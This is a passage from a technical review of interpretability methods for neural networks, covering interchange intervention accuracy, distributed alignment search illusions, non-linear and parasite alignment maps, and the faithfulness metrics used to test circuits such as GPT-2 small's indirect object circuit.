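An explanation can misdescribe a variable even when its IIA is 100%. Geiger and colleagues also tested BERT, an older language model, on sentence pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The first sentence entails the second because a taxi is a kind of car. They found a subspace that behaved like the variable "the first word entails the second" in every swap. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and could also swap the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 97–98%. The network apparently stored the two words side by side and had not yet computed the relation between them. The same check on hierarchical equality scored 50–51%, so the network did store the relation in that task.

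Such a gap can arise because, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects, IIA compares only outputs, not the algorithm's variables or the steps that connect them. The method also requires writing down a full algorithm before studying the network, which rules out tasks for which nobody has one.

### What 85% leaves open

An IIA of 85%, like the one for output months, has an additional ambiguity. The failures might be scattered evenly, or the explanation might be right about most inputs and useless for the rest. Suppose swaps always work when the explanation holds for both inputs, and otherwise succeed at the guessing rate c. If it holds for a share f of inputs,

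IIA = f² + (1 − f²)c

On a yes/no task, where c is 0.5, an IIA of 85% then means f ≈ 0.84, so the explanation would be no better than guessing for about one input in six.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, give a method for finding those inputs. They keep the inputs that the network answers correctly and swap internal values between them in both directions. Two inputs are compatible if every swap between them gives the answer the explanation predicts. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are compatible, and train a classifier to predict whether new inputs belong to it.

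The first test used a version of GPT-2 small trained to answer "yes" if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, or if condition 3 holds. Each condition was true half the time. A deliberately crude explanation, that a certain place in layer 7 holds the final answer, got an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, one where conditions 1 and 2 always both held and one where they never did, so that the answer depended on condition 3 alone. These groups showed that the layer was evidently tracking condition 3 rather than the final answer.

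A short calculation shows how a wrong variable can score so well. When condition 3 holds in the source (half the time), the swapped network and the explanation both give "yes". Otherwise they agree only if "1 and 2 both hold" has the same value in the base and the source, which has a probability of (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. The expected IIA is

0.5 + 0.5 · 0.625 ≈ 0.81

Li and colleagues added "1 and 2 both hold" as a variable and repeated the process, which also revealed condition 1. They concluded that the network computes "(1 and 2) or 3" rather than "(1 or 3) and (2 or 3)", although the two formulas give the same answer as each other on every input.

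In their second case, a language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, read ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The explanation was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were compatible. The explanation worked for the first three statements and the last one, and failed for the six in between. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier given only the position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features.

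Li and colleagues tested a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that supposedly held the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities or between two Spanish-speaking ones. They interpreted this as a sign that the subspace had collapsed into a few coarse clusters. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another shouldn't change the model's answer, so a swap with no effect would also score well. The 98% is therefore very weak evidence that the subspace holds the language at all. An IIA for a group of cities, like an overall IIA, should be reported alongside the score that a swap with no effect would get.

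Discarding the inputs that fail raises an IIA, so the number of inputs kept matters as much as the score. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats the two as a trade-off. It assigns different algorithms to different parts of the input space, and counts a hypothesis as stronger when it covers more inputs with an algorithm that has intermediate steps. For example, "The model finds statements by position, with an IIA of 90%, when the statement is among the first three or the last" is a narrower claim than the original, but much more useful than an average over all ten positions.

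## How a swap test can be passed for the wrong reason

A wrong explanation can pass a swap test, even with a perfect score. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions that make the network give the predicted output when they are swapped, but it doesn't test whether the network normally uses those directions. A swap also combines parts of two activations, and no input may be able to produce the resulting mixture.

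### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, because its output weight is 0. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. The third unit alone determines the output on every input.

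Suppose somebody claims that x is stored along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two units. To test this, they swap along v from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1.

1. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5).
2. Along v, the base has the value 1/√2 and the source 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
3. Moving the base by that amount along v adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1).
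4. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as the explanation predicts.

The same happens for any pair of inputs, so the claim passes every swap even though v leaves out the only unit that carries x to the output. The disconnected unit supplies the information about the source, and the swap transfers it to the dormant unit. Swapping either unit alone leaves the output at 1.

Transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden activations, which the next matrix reduces to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues studied the layer-8 MLP on indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the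 repeated name, that later heads use it, and that this MLP contributes little.

They used DAS to find one direction for the name's position in the MLP and, for comparison, one in the residual stream just after layer 8. They measured each swap by how much it reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names:

reduction = 1 − (gap after the swap / gap before it)

A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher than the right one on average. The table also gives the share of swaps that changed the model's answer to the wrong name.

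| What they swapped | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation transfers everything the layer has computed about the name's position, and makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Swapping only one direction of that activation, however, removes almost half the gap. As in the small network, most of this effect depends on a disconnected part of the direction that does nothing by itself. By contrast, the residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when the part that the main name-reading heads ignore is removed.

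Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect most MLPs between two communicating components to contain such a direction, whether or not the network uses the MLP for the task.

A similar pattern appears for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping a learned direction in an MLP could make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the scores. These swaps are closely related to a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to one layer's weights. This may explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, and it means a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

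### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

They argue that good directions also have disconnected parts, because activations can vary in ways that don't affect later layers. Their example is the third unit of the small network, which alone produces the output. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect. Makelov and colleagues' test would therefore classify this unit as an illusion.

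This calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and if the connected part is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, but they expect this to make the loss of effect worse. In this network, rescaling removes the loss. It does the same for the illusory direction v, whose connected part points the same way, so the rescaled test accepts both directions. This happens because a network with a single output number has only one connected direction. The GPT-2 MLP has up to 768, and there the test did expose the learned direction.

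Wu and colleagues next object that an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4.2% amounts to finding nothing, given that the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They report IIAs of around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a single component that consistently removes half the gap is important. Still, a researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the MLP direction. Requiring a high IIA isn't enough in general, though, because v scores 100% in the small network.

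Wu and colleagues say they would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure". The small network can be read as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that v becomes the working direction in this example after a rotation of the hidden units. They also accept that a real MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the name's position and cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect appears with random weights and partly because such pairs would have to exist in almost every MLP between communicating components.

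Which side is right depends on the claim. The learned direction supports the claim that someone can change the model's answer by editing this MLP. But the −8% is strong evidence against the claim that the model uses this MLP to track the name's position, and Wu and colleagues' point about geometry doesn't explain that number. Claims of faithfulness are about what the model uses, so Makelov and colleagues have the better case here, although a disconnected part is not enough by itself to show that a direction is illusory.

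### A map that does the computing itself

DAS normally rotates the activations, but the theory behind it allows any invertible alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. Any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
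- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues argue that it seems to hold in practice.

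In a swap test, a map turns activations into new coordinates, the researcher replaces some of the base input's coordinates with the source input's, and the map turns the result back into an activation. Suppose, as a rough sketch, that the map encodes the identity of the input both in the coordinates to be swapped and in the remaining ones. After a swap, the first set identifies the source and the second identifies the base. The map can then look up the algorithm's prediction for that pair and return an activation that makes the network output it. For the hierarchical equality task with three shapes, a table with 6,561 entries would be enough. Without a swap, both sets identify the same input, and the map returns the original activation. The explanation passes every test because the map itself supplies the algorithm's predictions.

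The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made from reversible neural networks and compared them with rotations.

On the hierarchical equality task, rotations produced the familiar drop in score by the third layer. More flexible maps scored almost perfectly at every layer, so they gave no evidence about where the network computes equality. The most flexible map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with every map, but further experiments suggested that the map was too small for it.

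The results were more extreme for indirect object identification in the Pythia language models. The algorithm's only variable recorded the order of the names.

| Pythia model | Can it do the task? | Score with a flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, 31M to 410M parameters | No | Perfect at every size |
| Trained, 31M and 70M | No | High enough to align, but lower than with random weights |
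| Trained, 410M | Yes, from about training step 3,000 | Nearly perfect throughout training with the largest map |

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. A network with random weights has no learned method for finding the indirect object, so its perfect score must come from the map.

### What the proposed remedies assume

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace, which is true of some variables but apparently not all. If the network stores a variable in another form, a test limited to linear maps will reject a correct explanation. In the 410M model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which makes it more believable than a score that is perfect from the start, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument.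 The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, a sign that it too may have learned part of the task.

Another remedy is to limit the map's complexity, or to report how the score rises as complexity increases. This assumes that the network's real encoding is simpler than the spurious ones. Researchers have debated for years how complex a probe may be without reaching agreement, so a limit for alignment maps would be somewhat arbitrary too.

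Testing on new data assumes that a genuine match generalises and a spurious one doesn't. How much the new data differ from the training data matters a lot. The flexible maps scored almost perfectly on held-out sentences but failed when the training and test sentences used different names, so unseen sentences alone were not a hard enough test.

Of these remedies, testing on new values of the variable seems the most useful, because it doesn't require knowing how the network encodes information. Running the same search on a network with random weights is a good addition.

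### Linear maps that join unrelated features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a swap test that uses a linear map can also be passed for the wrong reason. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model. Its value is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 if she is a woman, and it has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Another direction in the same layer makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping in a woman's value also pushes the verb towards the plural. The swap test will then support the false claim that the model writes "the man is" but "the woman are" because of the subject's gender.

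They call the combination a parasite feature. Unlike a dormant pathway, it may consist of two parts that the model normally uses. A real model needs gender to choose between "he" and "she", and the verb direction for ordinary plurals. Removing disconnected parts therefore won't necessarily expose the problem.

They prove that an invertible linear map can make such a link if one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

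The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation, applies another linear transformation to two of the coordinates, and swaps one of them. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to make the verb follow the subject's gender on held-out sentences. A rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The more worrying case is one that a researcher might believe. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B does this too, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. An existing benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible variable, but rotations had failed to find it. The new map succeeded. The paper gives three reasons to think that it had not found a real carry:

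- Ablating the two coordinates reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average.
- The direction that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a variable the model probably does use, the subject's number, the two were closely aligned.
- The researchers could link the same carry signal to adding or subtracting numbers other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

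The last result is the most convincing. The ablation is weaker evidence because other parts of the model may compensate, and because 98.8% is slightly below the range for random pairs, which had a spread of 0.13 points. The two directions are also harder to call unrelated here than in the gender example, since a model that adds has to handle carries somehow. *Parasite Features* defines "causally independent" only informally, so borderline cases will still require judgement.

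### When a part has more effect than the whole

Swapping only the component along a DAS direction often changes the output more than swapping the entire activation does. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigate where the excess comes from. They use the full swap, called whole-state patching, as the reference because it involves no learning and transfers everything the network has computed at that point.

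Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives how strongly the output score responds to each coordinate. For small changes,

effect of swapping everything = w · Δ

effect of swapping along a unit vector d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The effects of swapping each direction in a full orthogonal set add up to the effect of swapping them all at once. Swapping only some of them can therefore have a larger effect than swapping them all only if swapping the rest would move the output the opposite way.

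Suppose the two activations differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output weights them by w = (1, 1). Swapping everything has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along (1, 0), the direction that stores the variable. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, because it leaves out a perpendicular direction whose effect is −0.207. The halfway direction therefore scores highest even though the variable isn't stored there. If w is (0, 1) instead, the output doesn't depend on the coordinate that changes. Swapping everything then has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, as with a dormant pathway.

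DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer approaches 1, so it rewards an effect larger than the network's own. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first tested the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Swapping only the learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the input in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of replacing the input. When they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, the median difference from that effect was 3%.

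In six smaller models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B read a movie review, swapping the whole activation at one verb moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the input would have, while swapping along the learned direction moved it 86% as far. At 4,300 sites, only the learned direction had a significant positive effect, although most of these effects were small. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their values from the unedited run, the learned direction's total excess over whole-state patching fell by 58%, which means that much of the excess depended on changes in attention.

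Testing on new data did not solve this problem. On new prompts about attributes such as a city's language, the excess remained in 223 of the 224 cases where a larger effect was possible. A direction that has too large an effect on one city has too large an effect on all of them, so the excess does not come from memorisation, which new data could reveal.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide how much a learned direction's effect exceeds that of whole-state patching, because it counts only whether each swap gives the predicted answer. Once every swap does, a larger effect doesn't raise the score. The excess does raise IIA at other sites, and the learned direction had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites where its effect was larger.

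On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating linguistic features, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. Part of its lead therefore reflects what DAS is trained to do, not better localisation. A sentiment direction was also reported to score 109.8%, on a scale where swapping everything scores exactly 100%. That result may be noise, because a re-run gave 114.7% with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

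Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of whole-state patching at the same site and the ratio between the two. Because sites can work together, they also patch each site jointly with one other part of the sentence and use the larger contribution. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect, the learned effect shouldn't count as evidence that the network uses the site. The check takes at most five forward passes per pair of inputs, including an extra run with attention held fixed.

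The comparison measures the size of an effect, so it can't show whether a direction is the right one. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as swapping everything. Their residual stream direction has a larger effect than swapping everything (140.7% against 123.6%), yet it passed their other tests. The comparison also works only for pairs of inputs where swapping everything should give the same answer as swapping the variable. This is true for the name's position, but not for the carry in the example above, where swapping everything should give 29 and swapping the carry should give 81.

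### When learned blocks keep their meaning

Even a genuine variable may not have a fixed set of coordinates. Methods such as sparse autoencoders can spread one concept over a block of coordinates, and a second training run may arrange those coordinates differently. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which rearrangements are harmless.

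If an explanation is correct and has one block of coordinates for each concept, it stays correct after any invertible change to the coordinates within a block. The coordinates can also move to new positions, as long as the researcher tracks which ones belong to which concept. This holds for every correct explanation built on those blocks. Any other invertible change breaks at least one of these explanations, though a particular one may still survive.

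Mixing two blocks causes trouble because setting one concept no longer means setting one block. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and a new representation stores x₂ unchanged but replaces x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Setting x₁ to 0 then requires setting y₁ to 0 if x₂ is 0 and to 1 if x₂ is 1, so no single value of y₁ stands for "x₁ is 0".

Researchers should swap whole blocks rather than individual coordinates within them, and match blocks to concepts again after retraining. Zaghw and colleagues transferred edits between small, separately trained autoencoders on synthetic data and found that the edits had approximately the same effects. Their theorem can't establish that the original explanation was right. It also allows changes of any complexity within a block, so it doesn't rule out a map that does the computing itself.

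### Checks to ask for

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on a network with random weights | Maps that do the computing; dormant pathways that don't depend on training | Parasite features that join two learned features |
| Test on values absent from training, such as new names | Maps that memorise their training examples | Parasite features and inflated effects that generalise |
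| Swap the whole activation at the same site | Dormant pathways in parts the network doesn't use; inflated effects | Wrong directions whose effect happens to be the right size |
| Remove the disconnected part of the direction and swap again | Dormant pathways | Parasite features whose parts are both in normal use |
| Fit the same kind of map to an algorithm known to be false | Parasite features; maps that do the computing | Mistakes that affect only the explanation under test |
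| Ablate the learned directions and repeat the task | Parasite features that the network doesn't need | Real features, if the network has a backup and the test wrongly rejects them |
| Retrain with the whole-state effect as the target | Inflated effects | Wrong directions that can reach the same target |

For a linear map, a reviewer should at least ask for the whole-activation swap and the false algorithm. The first takes only a few extra runs, and the second can reuse the original training code with different labels. If the map is not linear, the reviewer also needs the results on random weights and on new values, because without them even a score of 100% may be no evidence about the network.

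## Does the behaviour survive when everything outside the explanation is removed?

An explanation can describe some parts of a network correctly and leave out others that do the same job. Swap tests may miss the omission, because the rest of the network keeps running while the researcher changes one value. A more direct check is to keep only the parts included in the explanation, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Researchers mostly apply this test to circuits, and the most studied language-model circuit is the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

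### The indirect object circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed the task to 26 of them. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads work roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up that signal and steer later heads away from "John".
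3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it, so the model outputs "Mary".

The circuit also includes two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers, which take over the copying when the regular ones stop working.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the output score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

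"Interpretability in the Wild" ran its circuit alone by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over sentences that used the same template but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These averages preserve the grammar of the original sentence but not the information about which name occurs twice. All the MLPs stayed in place, and the model fails at the task if every MLP after the first is removed. The test therefore shows which heads are enough when the MLPs are present.

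### Why recovery is not enough

Let F be the average logit difference, M the full network and C the circuit. Wang and colleagues set three criteria, given here under the names used so far:

circuit recovery score = F(C) / F(M)

ablation completeness: for every subset K of C, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small

minimality: for every part v of C, there is a set K for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large

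Recovery is the special case of completeness in which K is empty. To see how much the other subsets add, suppose heads A and B can each do the same job alone, so the score is 4 if at least one works and 0 if neither does.

| Heads removed | Full network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | – | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | – | 0 |

The circuit {A} recovers 100% of the behaviour. But removing A eliminates the behaviour in the circuit and doesn't affect it in the full network, so someone relying on the circuit would wrongly expect the network to lose it too. The circuit {A, B} matches the network in every row.

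Minimality guards against the opposite mistake, including components that do nothing. Adding an idle head D to {A, B} would change none of these numbers, so D fails the criterion whatever K is. B passes because it makes a difference of 4 once A is removed. Without the set K, the formula would miss this difference and B would look idle too.

GPT-2 small does have backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Ablating one head at a time tends to miss such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares this method with ranking heads by their effect when other heads have already been ablated. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ablating single heads scored 0.60 to 0.75 at identifying the backups, depending on the replacement value. The conditional ranking scored 0.94 to 0.97.

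### How the circuit did

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the network's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour. Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. A head passed if there was some set of the circuit's other heads such that, once they were removed, removing that head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value.

Completeness is harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets, whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), and subsets found by a greedy search for the largest mismatch between circuit and network. Random subsets and whole classes gave small mismatches. The greedy search found subsets whose removal left the circuit and network 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the normal score (the match with the recovery figure is a coincidence). These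 subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues mostly couldn't interpret them. So the circuit is incomplete, but this test didn't show what it was missing.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the network's, closer than the full circuit's, so recovery alone would have favoured the simpler circuit. But removing random subsets of its heads from both the circuit and the network was enough to show that it was incomplete.

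### Choices that change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-tested the indirect object circuit, changing one methodological choice at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
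| Replace activations with values from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the average from more sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Substantially higher |

Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating a connection affects only one of those components. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, which best represents the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%. Some other combinations of methodological choices gave scores below 0%.

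A researcher can test whether a circuit reproduces the network's output either by ablating everything outside the circuit on a normal input, or by starting from an altered input and restoring the circuit's normal activations. The second method is a weaker test of whether the circuit is enough on its own, because restoring activations lets information from the normal input spread through connections outside the circuit.

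Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. The same 26 heads recovered 96% of the behaviour when the replacement values were averages, 64% when they came from another sentence, and 91% when they were constants fitted to do as little damage as possible.

The result can depend heavily on what replaces the rest of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports circuits that preserved a model's prediction in 33% of cases when everything else was set to zero, but in only 3% when everything else was replaced with resampled values. Zeros gave the higher figure because they removed the effect of parts outside the circuit that normally make the predicted word less likely.

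### How a percentage can leave the range from 0 to 100

This kind of opposition explains most of the strange scores. Suppose some heads add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, so that the network's total is 3. A circuit with only the helpful heads scores 5/3, or 167%, and one with only the opposing heads scores −2/3, or −67%. A score above 100% therefore means that the circuit has left out something that suppresses the behaviour.

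The order of averaging matters because the denominator, the network's logit difference, is very small on some sentences. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs add up to 4.5, so averaging the logit differences first gives a recovery of 100%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

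Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives a more stable score but hides that the circuit in this example doesn't match the network on either sentence. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the real circuit. Its scores varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### The replacement value is part of the question

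Some choices in designing an ablation test have a right answer. If a circuit consists of connections, the test should ablate connections, and if it specifies token positions, the ablation should be position-specific. But Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct replacement value, because the task the circuit has to perform depends on which value is used.

Whether a connection needs to be in the circuit can depend on how it is removed. A clear example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so there is no doubt about how it works. It takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every string. Replacing that connection's value with one from another string changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing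 it with zero removes the position information and breaks the program.

Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this transformer. They had searched using resampled values, but the reference circuit was the one needed when removed parts are set to zero. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit needed under resampling as the reference, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

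In the indirect-object task, replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages preserves the information that the next word should be a name. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between names. A researcher who also wants to explain why the model outputs a name at all should replace those activations with zeros instead.

Resampled values can also introduce a different answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that Pythia 2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the network's activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the model named that athlete's sport. A circuit that scored 20% would be worse than the first baseline but better than the second, so researchers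 need to report the score of the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated.

### Replacement values that do the least damage

Li and Janson explain the problem by separating two effects of ablation. Deletion removes information that the network needs, and only this effect shows how much a part matters. Spoofing adds misleading information, such as another athlete's sport or a mixture of values that never occurred in training.

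Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces a part's activation with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over inputs of D(output with the part set to a, normal output)

where D is a measure of mismatch such as KL divergence. They find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the average activation. They also prove that no other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. A replacement drawn at random does the average of the damage its possible values would do, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value. Any extra damage from zeros, averages or resampling must therefore be spoofing.

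By this measure, spoofing caused most of the damage that earlier ablations found. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacing the component's output with zeros, 18% as much as resampling it and 33% as much as replacing it with its average. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best one Li and Janson found under optimal ablation had a mismatch 62% lower than the best under averages and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

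Li and Janson also searched for circuits better than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size reduced the mismatch by 29%. Under the other replacement values, smaller circuits reduced it by 84–85%. They count this in favour of optimal ablation, since researchers had built the original circuit through careful analysis and it probably contains the important parts. That argument is weaker than the proof, because the completeness test had already found gaps in the hand-built circuit.

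Fitting the constants to the network's output can make a circuit look more faithful than it is, because constants can restore a general tendency even though they carry no information about a particular input. If a model answers "yes" to 95% of a set of questions, well-chosen constants might reproduce most of its behaviour with an empty circuit. The tuned lens owed its advantage in early layers to a constant of this kind. Researchers should therefore fit constants for the empty circuit too, and report its score next to that of the circuit being tested.

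### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A recovery score doesn't come with a standard for what counts as good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace it with three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the network each outscore the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the network's normal scores.
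- **Minimality:** removing any connection matters more than removing most irrelevant ones. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the test adds random paths to the circuit.

They ran the tests on two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
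| Induction (continues repeated text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completes lists of Python arguments) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than (picks an end year after the start year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

About 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about 50% of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed with little effect on how well the circuit matched the network. This is consistent with the earlier minimality result because the two tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested each head using a set K chosen to reveal that head's effect, while Shi and colleagues tested single connections with the rest of the circuit in place, which makes a backup appear unnecessary.

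Failing the equivalence or independence test is more informative than passing it, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't show a difference. A small sample therefore makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often the tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also measures how often the circuit outscores the full model but not by how much, so a circuit that is far too confident on half the inputs and far too hesitant on the other half would pass.

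Looser tests compare the circuit with random ones. The indirect object circuit matched the network significantly better than random circuits did, even when those contained 90% of the network's connections, so it is clearly not an arbitrary selection. But beating random circuits of equal size is easy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of connections it was compared with. This comparison can expose a worthless circuit, but it can't identify the best of several reasonable ones.

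### A benchmark for methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compare ways of finding circuits. They build the empty circuit into the recovery score:

f = (score of circuit − score of empty circuit) / (score of network − score of empty circuit)

An f of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and an f of 1 means that it has the same average logit difference as the network. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Mueller and colleagues then summarise f over all sizes in two ways:

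CPR (circuit performance ratio) = area under f

CMD (circuit-model distance) = area between f and 1

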